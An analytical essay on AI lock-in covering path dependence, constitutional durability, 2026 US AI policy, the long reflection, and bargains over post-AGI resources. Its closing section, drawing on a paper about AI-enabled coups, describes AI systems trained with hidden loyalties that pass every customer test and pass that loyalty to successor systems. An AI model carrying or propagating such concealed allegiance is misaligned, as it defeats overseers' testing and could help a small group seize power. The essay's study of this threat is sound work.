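The two sides hardly disagree about aliens. Hanson expects a civilisation from Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues treat aliens as the main exception to their claim, and expect the first sighting to be billions of years away. A regime that lasted a billion years before meeting aliens would easily meet their definition of lock-in.

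### From feasible to likely

Lock-in could be feasible and still be unlikely, since people might not want it or might fail to agree on it. Karnofsky suggests that it becomes likely given enough time. A society that rejects lock-in can always choose it later, but may never be able to reverse that choice, even if it wanted lock-in for only a few years.

This argument depends on the yearly chance of lock-in staying above some minimum. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 every year, the chance of lock-in within 10,000 years is about 63%, and eventually it is almost certain. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every century, the chance that lock-in ever happens is only about 1.4%. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if something makes lock-in permanently unlikely, the world has already stabilised in at least one respect. That is true by their definition, but most people who worry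 about lock-in do not fear a world that has permanently ruled out tyranny and left everything else open.

They also give some reasons why people might choose stability. AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that even rulers who only wanted to stay in power for life would need far more stable institutions than exist today. Once those institutions existed, making them last a thousand times longer might take little extra effort. A government could also plan for a few decades of stability and extend it as the technology improved, without deciding everything at the start. Rivals who don't trust one another could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise.

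However, Finnveden and colleagues think getting the different parties to agree is a much bigger obstacle than the expense. They don't estimate how likely lock-in is, but they give a rough probability of at least 20% that it is feasible for a society to stay stable for a trillion years, the longest period they consider.

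## Which early decisions are likely to last?

An early decision is most likely to last if its effects make it harder to reverse. If technology that can make values and institutions permanent is ever developed, it will preserve whichever ones are in place at the time, so it matters which of today's decisions will still be in force by then.

### Two urns

The usual mathematical example of path dependence is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the next draw is red with a probability of two thirds.

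The share of red balls jumps around, but on average it doesn't move. If r of the n balls are red, the expected share after one more draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n.

The expected final share of red balls is therefore their current share. After one red draw, that is two thirds. After ten red draws in a row, the urn holds 11 reds and one blue, so the expected final share is eleven twelfths.

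Early draws affect the expected final share far more than late ones. The first draw moves it by 17 percentage points, but once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, a draw moves it by only about 0.05 points. The share always settles eventually, but every final share is equally likely before the first draw, so nobody can predict where it will settle.

If each ball drawn instead goes back with one of the opposite colour, a run of reds makes blue more likely, and the share of red always ends up at one half. Even if this urn starts with 11 reds and one blue, the expected share of red falls to 50.4% by the time it holds 120 balls.

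Railway gauges work like the first urn, because each new line has to fit existing lines. Prices are more like the second, because a shop that charges too much loses customers and has to lower its prices. It is often hard to tell at the start which of these processes a new law or institution will follow.

### The case that this century is an early draw

A common objection to trying to improve the distant future is that the effects will "wash out", or fade over time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that some effects of this century's events will persist. He looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse.

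Besides institutions run by AGI, MacAskill describes three mechanisms that give people more control over what comes after them: immortality, the power to design new beings and the power to edit one's own mind. He imagines a Stalin who uploaded himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A future dictator might not need secret police, because designers could make every new citizen sincerely support the regime. Free people could also lock in their own beliefs. A believer might make his faith immune to future evidence, and social pressure might push others to do the same with their political views.

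The other mechanisms reduce disruption. MacAskill lists an end to new inventions, an end to foreign rivals, and a lasting advantage for defenders. The last would let several powers each keep what they held. He thinks star systems might be easy to defend, in which case the first division of them would shape every later one.

One reader made this case more briefly in a comment on MacAskill's forum summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better ...?* The reader argued that technological, economic and demographic changes cause much of the change in values and institutions, and that because those changes will slow greatly after a period of explosive growth, values and institutions would change more slowly too. This is partly persuasive, but values might also drift through fashion or argument even when technology, the economy and population are stable.

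MacAskill also expects short-term power to turn into long-term power, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is very likely to survive for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. At that rate, 17 stages would take it past a million years. If "very likely" means 90% at each stage, its chance of surviving all 17 is about 17%, and at 95% it is about 42%. To do much better, the government has to become more secure with each stage, as well as plan further ahead.

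MacAskill's overall estimate is that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread), mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. By coincidence, the first draw from the Pólya urn removes exactly a third of the variance in the final share, reducing it from 1/12 to 1/18. A third is a large reduction for one century, but MacAskill still expects two thirds of the variance to remain afterwards. He gives the figure as a personal judgement, without a derivation.

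People who think the effects of our actions fade over time often make an exception for extinction. MacAskill replies that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If no civilisation ever re-emerged on Earth, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here. Similarly, an AI civilisation would probably carry on after an AI takeover. This is a good reply to people who worry only about extinction or takeover, but it doesn't address the doubt that anyone can predict such long-run effects.

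MacAskill used to argue that the present era is very unlikely to be especially influential, and Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) was a reply to that argument. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises MacAskill's claims that society is relatively plastic now and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

Prediction is probably the hardest of his conditions to meet. Someone might be sure that American or Chinese dominance would shape the next million years and still not know which would be better.

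### A feedback loop between chatbots and their users

Nearly all of these mechanisms need technology that doesn't exist yet. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a reinforcing process in chatbots that people already use. Developers train language models on what people write, people pick up ideas from the models' answers, and developers train new models on what those people write. A user may take the chatbot for an independent source when it is partly repeating what the user and others already believed, and so count the same evidence twice, and again in the next round. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this could eventually leave a population stuck with false beliefs.

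In the paper's mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements, reports an overall estimate to the AI and receives the AI's summary of everyone's estimates. The AI gives each person's report a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's summary a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own information.

The outcome depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, the factor by which the loop multiplies a belief on each trip to the AI and back. If the product is below 1, the echoes die away and everybody converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the earliest errors outweigh all later evidence and the group becomes certain of a false number. With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1.

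Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group gets larger, so the bar may be higher than it sounds. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people, both of which would pull beliefs back towards the truth.

The team then ran a simulation with written opinions instead of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, played 100 people and one authority discussing four contested claims from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, including that population decline will be good for future generations. In each round, the authority read all the opinions and issued a summary, and the simulated people revised their views according to a preset level of trust. Another model rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged to around 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth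 Bader Ginsburg, for example, opinions started in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and formed a single cluster near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The result held across eight runs, but the experiment is a weak test. The simulated people had instructions to consult the authority and received no new evidence from outside, so little in the set-up could have reversed their drift to the extremes. One language model also played every part, so the drift may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

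For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year through a third-party website. They used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation, arranged the concepts in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. A score of 1 means the concepts are all unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that two concepts typically share a branch of about a thousand.

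If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever a new model version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. The evidence for a general fall was mixed, since diversity on moral, political and religious concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The version changes fitted the prediction better. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data, though other measures gave conflicting results for one of them.

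A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were, the date, their language and other factors. Diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). On the two significant measures, each update was associated with a small drop, about a seventh of a standard deviation of the variation that the analysis left unexplained.

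The drops could have other causes. A new version has different abilities, so people may use it for different tasks, whether or not its developer trained it on recent user messages. Some users may have moved specialised work between the more capable model and the cheaper one. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. Comparing trends before and after a switch accounts for gradual changes in who uses the site, but it can't separate the effect of the training data from the effects of the version's other changes.

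Qiu and colleagues are not yet certain why the drops occur. They propose randomised trials, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. Even a clear result would show only that people had begun to write about a narrower range of ideas, not that they had adopted a false belief that would last for generations.

### How long founding rules last

The record for constitutions is much longer and includes the failures. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) counted 736 constitutions since 1789 and found an average lifespan of 14.9 years and a median of eight. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and less than ten in Africa. According to a description of their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, half last more than 19 years. This is higher than the 2006 median, probably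 because the book allows for constitutions that are still in force.

Some constitutions last far longer than luck would explain. If half of the surviving constitutions failed every 19 years, about one in 40 would reach 100 years. The Local reports that 14 out of 900 have done so, or about one in 64, a lower share that is unsurprising because many of the others are too young. At the same failure rate, only about one in 5,700 would reach 237 years, the age of the US Constitution in 2026.

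In *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), Elkins told the University of Illinois that the American public quickly "enshrined" its constitution. His paper with Ginsburg and Melton adds that American political life has grown around the document's peculiar rules, which makes it harder to replace. Ginsburg and Melton attribute the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution to how easy it is to amend. A constitution that survives through amendment may eventually preserve little of what its founders decided.

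Good design doesn't guarantee that a constitution will survive, and even one that survives may not influence how a country is governed. Many people considered Thailand's 1997 constitution a model, but a coup ended it after nine years. Mexico's 1917 constitution has survived, but it did not match the country's actual politics until the 1940s.

MacAskill supports his argument with the example of the US. The founders' liberal values have persisted in recognisable form, and if the US were first to build superintelligence, institutions enforced by AI might preserve them for much longer. But the US is perhaps the most durable of the hundreds of examples he could have chosen.

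Still, the short lives of most constitutions are weaker evidence against him than they seem, because a decision made in 2026 has to survive ordinary politics only until somebody has the technology to make it permanent. Half of the constitutions in force at any time fail within 19 years. A rule that durable would have about a 70% chance of still being in force if the technology took ten years to arrive, and about an 11% chance if it took 60.

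### Decisions made in 2026

The urns and the constitutions suggest that a new rule is more likely to last if others copy it, if it gives someone a reason to defend it, and if it becomes harder to change over time.

AI companies have copied the practice of writing model specifications. *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and Google DeepMind's looser guidelines. But a few employees write each document, mostly in private, and no outsider enforces it. A company can rewrite its specification at any time, so the wording of any 2026 version will probably not last long.

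The arrangement in which developers decide for themselves is more likely to last, because these companies have good reason to defend it. Its opponents include a group of 13 scholars and practitioners, Frazier among them, who want to give the public a say.

An AI developer would find it harder to change its specification if hospitals, courts and other developers had planned around it. James Tillman, who writes for Forethought, includes "coordination and common knowledge" among the criteria for a good specification. Early choices might become even harder to undo if AI systems trained on one version helped to draft the next.

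The US government's control over model releases began much more abruptly. On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a framework for developers to volunteer their models for assessment, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, which returned on 1 July.

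Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that this left open whether the government was singling Anthropic out. Officials repeated their own precedent within two weeks. By the end of June, OpenAI had also agreed, under government pressure, to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that officials had vetted.

It is less clear who would defend the practice. Security agencies gain influence from it, and Just Security describes the administration's style of regulation as partly built on alliances with "self-interested private sector elites". Large companies might tolerate a review that smaller rivals would struggle to get through. But Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied while objecting to the process as a long-term default, and warns that the restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

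For now, a president could easily abolish the practice. The administration finished its framework in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export-control law is a strained basis for the action against Anthropic. The classified test might make the practice harder to abolish. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that such a benchmark is the "scaffolding" a mandatory system would need. Once agencies have the staff and equipment to run the test, a later president may find it easier to keep than to dismantle.

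Government review might also last because each administration finds that it needs some version of it. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety test results, and Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office. Sixteen months later, his administration was reportedly building something very similar from scratch (Loesel, 2026). This looks more like the second urn, with the models' growing abilities pushing policy back to much the same place. If so, some kind of review would probably have appeared whatever officials did in June. The early decisions may matter more for how review works, including how much of it is secret and whether it rests on law or informal pressure.

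Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing". Outsiders would do some of the checking at each company, and the company's board would supervise independently.

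The Accord partly repeats earlier promises. According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), seven companies pledged in July 2023 to test their systems internally and externally, partly through independent experts. Four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) have now signed the Accord too. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced that Apple had joined the 15 previous signatories of the earlier pledges, and noted that Biden's executive order had built on those commitments. Trump rescinded the order six months after that announcement.

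The Accord now has the beginnings of an organisation. Its task force adopted a charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed deadlines with the companies on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, with no penalty for missing the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan 2026). If the companies comply, the auditors and monitoring teams will have a professional interest in keeping the system going.

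The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. A statute would make the Accord much harder to abandon. Without one, a company can leave and face only some bad publicity, and the next president can drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

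## Should binding decisions be made early or postponed?

Decisions about what the future is for should mostly wait, but an agreement to share power may have to come early, because whoever comes out ahead will have no reason to sign it afterwards. Somebody must be able to enforce the delay and hold future parties to the agreement, and either task may require the sort of lasting power that people wanted time to think about.

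### The case for waiting

The best minds of the past made moral mistakes with full confidence, so people today are probably making some too. MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and took ethics seriously but defended slavery, in a 2018 interview collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) extends the argument to space. If people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago it might have been segregation, and today it might be factory farming.

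Other mistakes would be harder to spot. According to totalism, a leading theory of population ethics, a population's value is its total welfare. Under critical-level theories, it is the sum of how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. If a trillion people each have a welfare of 0.5 and the threshold is 1, the population's value is plus 500 billion under totalism and minus 500 billion under the critical-level theory. Philosophers still disagree about whether filling the galaxy with such lives would be wonderful or terrible.

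Waiting seems to sacrifice little by comparison. In a civilisation that lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of thought is the same share as seven hours in an 80-year life. Even if moral philosophy made no progress in that time, people would learn more about what is physically possible. They could also still make a binding decision after waiting, but they could not undo a permanent mistake.

The main drawback of waiting is the risk that something goes wrong in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has a 60% chance of choosing well now and an 80% chance after 10,000 years of thought. Waiting is better only if the society has more than a 75% chance of getting through those years intact, which allows a yearly risk of ruin of about 1 in 35,000. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk for this century at one in six. If that level of risk continued, it would cancel the gain from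 waiting in about 160 years. This is why MacAskill and Ord both want to remove the main dangers first.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects that leaving decisions to people in the future helps most if those in control are careful and open-minded, in which case they will avoid most bad futures anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible before anyone compassionate has a say. That is a good reason to work on preventing such events now, but it doesn't show that anyone should settle the big moral questions now.

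### From the long reflection to viatopia

MacAskill and Ord called their version of postponement the "long reflection". In MacAskill's 2018 description, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Perhaps 10 billion people then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without settling other stars or committing to any one way of doing moral philosophy. If they never agree, they could compromise by devoting part of the universe to art and human flourishing and part to pure bliss.

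Ord still thinks the process should ideally take thousands of years. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he said critics such as Hanson attack a straw man when they describe it as a ban on all new technology. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. He also doesn't want a formal structure, because philosophy, politics and religion have produced moral progress over 3,000 years without one, and a formal process might get stuck.

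In the post under discussion, *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) doubts that time to think is the main thing people lack. Dai argues that humans are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. These flaws could derail a reflection from the start, so Dai thinks humanity can become secure only once it has largely corrected them. Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing, but still wanted to "put out the current fires" first.

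MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the word for a society that has not reached its final form but is well placed to achieve something close to the best possible future. MacAskill thinks people can recognise such a society without knowing what that future would look like, just as lost hikers can tell that they should climb to higher ground and look around. His tentative list of what such a society needs includes abundance, low catastrophic risk, open options and debates that better arguments tend to win.

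A footnote defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 50% chance of that outcome and a 50% chance of a worthless one would just qualify.

MacAskill defines viatopia as any state with good enough prospects, and he treats the long reflection, a particular activity that takes a long time, as one proposal for it. By his definition, a society that had already made many binding decisions could be a viatopia if it had made them well, and a society that spent 10,000 years in debate might not be one if the debate was likely to go wrong.

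The two ideas may also differ in timing. Viatopia describes a society after superintelligence. Ord pictured the long reflection coming before superintelligence, and thinks MacAskill did too. The 2018 interviews suggest otherwise, since MacAskill described a world with vastly more intelligence than today's and agreed with an interviewer who put AGI, and perhaps superintelligence, before the philosophy. The disagreement matters in practice because, on Ord's version, the first thing to postpone is superintelligence itself.

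### Months or thousands of years

In 2018, MacAskill spoke of a reflection lasting 10,000 years or even a million. By 2026, he thought superintelligence might do so much thinking that the process "might not need to last very long in calendar time". *For A Deep Reflection* suggests a few years.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, also by MacAskill, leaves the length of the process open. The country that leads in AI could pause frontier development for one month, then extend the pause if its leaders decided they needed more time. Or it could invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI. The delegates might agree only on a one-year constitution, then renegotiate when it expired. MacAskill says the whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people insist on doing all the reflection themselves.

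This is the benign counterpart of lock-in escape velocity, and it too depends on every stage succeeding. If leaders were 90% likely to renew a one-month pause each time, it would have about a 31% chance of lasting a year. The first month, at least, looks feasible. Parrack, writing for Forethought, argues that the United States could probably slow down without losing to China, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China does.

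In *How long is the long reflection?*, which Forethought published on 5 November 2026, Stefan Torges replied to the suggestion that the long reflection could take months. He separates reflection into learning, which means getting more accurate beliefs, and becoming, which means changing what one values. AI can speed up learning enormously, but Torges thinks becoming happens at the pace of a human life.

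Suppose an AI simulates a man thousands of times and reports that, if he became a more whole person, he would give up his desire for revenge. He still wants revenge, because he has only learned how he would change and hasn't yet changed. Different simulations may also lead him to different values, and Torges denies that any one of them has a special claim to be right. The man could hand his decisions to an AI, but he would first have to choose between one that serves his present values and one that serves the values he would come to have.

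Predicting his choice would not help either. The prediction has not helped him decide if he would have made the same choice without hearing it, and if hearing it changes what he does, the AI has partly made the choice for him. Torges concludes that an AI can act as a teacher or a friend in this process, but that reflecting for only months means handing the future to versions of ourselves who would seem alien to us.

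Torges's argument is weaker if there are moral facts and anyone who grasps them feels compelled to act on them, because learning those facts would then be enough to motivate people. He accepts this, but points out that most views of morality don't imply it. He may also underestimate how fast values can change. Some people give up meat after watching one film about a slaughterhouse, and MacAskill suggested in 2018 that AI could create new moral experiences as well as arguments. Even so, MacAskill thought it would be "reckless" to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that AI systems supply the arguments and people judge them, perhaps with a long, gradual handover.

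Torges gives a good reason to doubt a reflection lasting months, but little reason to want one lasting millennia. Unless people live far longer, those who begin a 10,000-year reflection will die before it ends, so from their point of view it also leaves the future to strangers. His argument fits best with a delay of decades, which gives people time to change their minds and still live with the result.

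A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* raised a different problem, which applies at any speed. Any step of an argument may contain an error, so long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against the world. If each of 50 steps is 99% reliable, the chain is right only about 61% of the time. The reader wants people to reflect while they expand, not before. That works if the early settlements can still change course, but *AGI and Lock-In* gives reasons to think some could make themselves permanent.

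### Who would enforce the delay?

Good intentions alone would not sustain a delay, because whoever breaks it first may gain a great deal. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Stocker points out that a group expecting a large reward for reaching the galaxy first would have a selfish reason to leave early. If others expected this, they would have even more reason to leave before that group. Stocker concludes that the long reflection would need authoritarian institutions to hold it together, which are the kind of thing it was supposed to examine first.

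The preparations raise the same problem. Stocker thinks the world might need a global government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, to remove the risk of nuclear war. If people have to live for thousands of years to see the reflection through, somebody must first decide that such long lives are good. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Long reflection*, concludes more broadly that it may not make sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages.

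Ord's narrower version needs much less enforcement. Governments would have to watch for large AI projects and interstellar launches but could leave most other activity alone. Ord admits that the two-stage picture is a simplification. But even his narrower version would need a body able to stop every such project anywhere for centuries, which would be one of the most powerful institutions in history. MacAskill's list for viatopia includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures, which is a modest form of lock-in.

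The enforcers might also never end the delay. Stocker asks why anyone who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would want to stop. If ending the delay took a broad consensus, a contented minority could keep it going. Stocker adds that the philosophers might defend whatever their own society depended on, as Aristotle defended slavery. A fixed end date would help prevent an endless delay, but it wouldn't address this bias.

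### Bargains that depend on ignorance

Postponement can also rule out some agreements about the future, as Moorhouse explains in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Both sides gain from these agreements only while neither knows how things will turn out, just as homeowners can insure against a lightning strike only before it happens.

Suppose two powers each have an even chance of ending up in control of everything, and the loser gets nothing. Each values a share of the total at its square root, so the first tenth is worth much more than the last. The gamble is worth

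½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5

to each side, while a guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Both prefer to share. A guaranteed quarter would be worth the same as the gamble, since √0.25 = 0.5, so each side would accept anything above that.

If the odds change so that power A wins with probability p, the gamble is worth p to A, so A accepts no share below p². Power B accepts no share below (1 − p)². The two sides can gain the remaining 2p(1 − p) by agreeing.

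| Chance that A wins | Smallest share A accepts | Smallest share B accepts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once A is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to give B anything. It loses its selfish reason to accept an equal split well before that, when its chances of winning pass about 71%.

Delay reduces the expected gains from a deal even if one side is already ahead. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning, which leaves 32% of the total to gain from a deal. News will soon move A's chance to 60% or 100%, with equal probability. The gain from a deal will then be 48% or zero, for an average of 24%. Moorhouse proves for his own example that both sides should expect the gains to shrink, as long as they update on the same evidence. The leader may want to hold out, but the weaker side can offer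 it a larger share of what they would otherwise lose by waiting.

His example uses the United States and China and assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of what they control. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser keeps one. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, so giving both sides that much leaves 98% of the total. The remainder falls to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to about 9% at 99%.

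The case depends heavily on these attitudes to risk. If both powers valued each additional unit as much as the last, they would gain nothing from a deal, whatever the odds. A government would prefer to gamble if it thought half the universe was nearly worthless while its enemy controlled the rest. Overconfidence could also prevent agreement. If each side in the square-root example thought it had a 75% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56% of the total. Moorhouse assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, but rivals in an arms race often disagree about them.

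He also considers bets between individuals. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that totalism is correct, and that resources would then do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources the same either way. Without a bet, each will have 50 units. Ben promises Ava his 50 if totalism proves correct, and she promises him six of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 units to 50.4, while the good that Ava expects to do nearly doubles. If they wait until they know whether totalism is correct, one of them will no longer want the bet.

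Moorhouse suggests that both sides choose an AI model in advance to settle the question. The model's verdict could satisfy the contract, but if Torges is right, part of the question has no answer to discover. Ava might then win the resources without the moral reason she had for wanting them.

### Who would keep the bargain?

A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Moorhouse's shorter version, objected that stronger parties have often dishonoured their deals. But an agreement can be worth signing even if the other side might break it. In the square-root example, a power that would be left with nothing if cheated should still sign if it thinks the chance of this is below about 29%. However, reputation and sanctions will hardly stop a side that expects to win outright by cheating, so the chance could easily be higher.

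Moorhouse describes several ways to lower it. The two powers could grow at the same pace, with each always able to disable the other's key systems. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that neither superpower could attack safely. Each side could hand some weapons to AI systems that would punish any breach, including their owner's. Or the two could build a joint military controlled by AI systems that enforce the treaty. He is unsure whether any of this would work, but is "more hopeful than not".

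The first two methods fail if either side can build a decisive weapon in secret. The third creates a force that neither power can resist, similar to the dominant institution that *AGI and Lock-In* describes. That force could preserve a bad treaty as reliably as a good one.

Timing is also a problem, because today's governments cannot bind their successors for centuries and the AI systems that might do so don't exist yet. By the time they do, one side may already be far ahead. The bargain has to be made while enforcement is possible and the outcome is still in doubt, and nobody knows whether there will be such a period. A shorter-term agreement would be easier to enforce. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which made it easier to sign while nobody knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. But if one side is stronger when a review comes, it can demand better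 terms.

Early deals also bring back the worry about deciding too soon. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. People might sell claims on other stars just as cheaply. Moorhouse suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of a future claim, and that a later AI model could cancel deals that were clearly foolish when the parties made them.

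He would also let early deals settle who owns resources without settling how the owners must use them. This is probably the best way to combine the two approaches, since two powers could agree now that neither will take everything, and decide the moral questions later. Dividing the future is also a moral decision, though, and the other 190 or so countries would have no part in it. Moorhouse says that voluntary deals leave nobody else worse off, which may be true if the alternative is a single winner that shares nothing. But in the square-root example, the two powers could give almost half of everything to the rest of the world and both still prefer the deal to the gamble.

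## Why might present constitutions fail once AI does the work of the state?

Present constitutions could fail without anyone amending them, because much of what restrains a government is its dependence on people. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, taxpayers and workers can withhold money and labour, and legislators and judges can usually understand enough of what a government is doing to object. Constitutions rarely mention these restraints, and AI could weaken all of them. The most convincing danger is that a small group would then deliberately seize power.

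### The people a government needs

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike, senior civil servants refused his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp fled after four days. The constitution could not have stopped him by itself, since he had already ignored it. If AI had run the ministries, the payment systems and the power stations, whoever controlled the AI would have decided whether he stayed in power.

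Elected leaders depend on other people too. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who used to work at the Department of Justice, argues that the main limits on American presidents have been practical rather than constitutional. He notes that no president can supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. Harry Truman joked that Eisenhower, a general, would give orders as president and "nothing will happen".

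AI could make those orders enforceable. An agency could train a model on the president's speeches and posts, then use it to check every memo. The president's views would in effect reach decisions that middle managers now handle, such as those on wetland permits and organic labels. In 2025 the administration used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation, and Rozenshtein notes that the same technique could rate messages for loyalty.

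*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains that officials have their own reasons to refuse an unlawful order. The law protects them from dismissal if they refuse, a later president might prosecute them if they obey, and some orders are against their conscience. None of these reasons applies to an AI system unless somebody builds it in. Officials can also tell the public about wrongdoing, as insiders did with the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, but developers will design government AI to keep secrets.

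Some laws also rely on officials' discretion. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that police and prosecutors would overlook trivial offences. If AI detects every offence and the government prosecutes them all, the law becomes much more severe without any change to its text.

The need for money restrained English kings. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, retells Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of this. Before 1688 the Crown often broke the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it higher interest. Afterwards Parliament controlled taxation and could credibly threaten to remove a king, which gave later monarchs selfish reasons to keep the bargain.

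A government that got most of its income from data centres and automated factories would have much less reason to bargain with its citizens. Several Gulf monarchies get most of their income from oil and gas, and none lets voters choose its ruler. Oil-rich Norway is a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run it.

Finally, overseers have to know what is going on. The law professor Ashley Deeks uses "double black box" to describe AI that even its designers cannot fully explain, operating inside a secret programme. Speed makes oversight even harder. Rozenshtein imagines a cyber-defence system that detects a probe of the power grid before dawn and disrupts a foreign military's networks within three minutes. The president hears about it at breakfast, and the leaders of Congress learn of it later from the news. Courts have a similar problem,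 because a judge can't forbid an action that is already over.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which a small group could exploit the loss of these restraints.

The most visible way a constitution could fail is for a leader to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally. Each replacement can look like an ordinary efficiency measure, and the systems may behave lawfully for years. The danger is that in a crisis they would obey the leader rather than the law.

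An AI system's loyalties can also be hidden. An insider at an AI company, or an intruder, might train a system to serve them secretly while it passes every test its customers run. If the army and the ministries then adopt that system, they will be relying on an AI that is loyal to someone else without knowing it. AI systems that help build their successors might pass this loyalty on to them.

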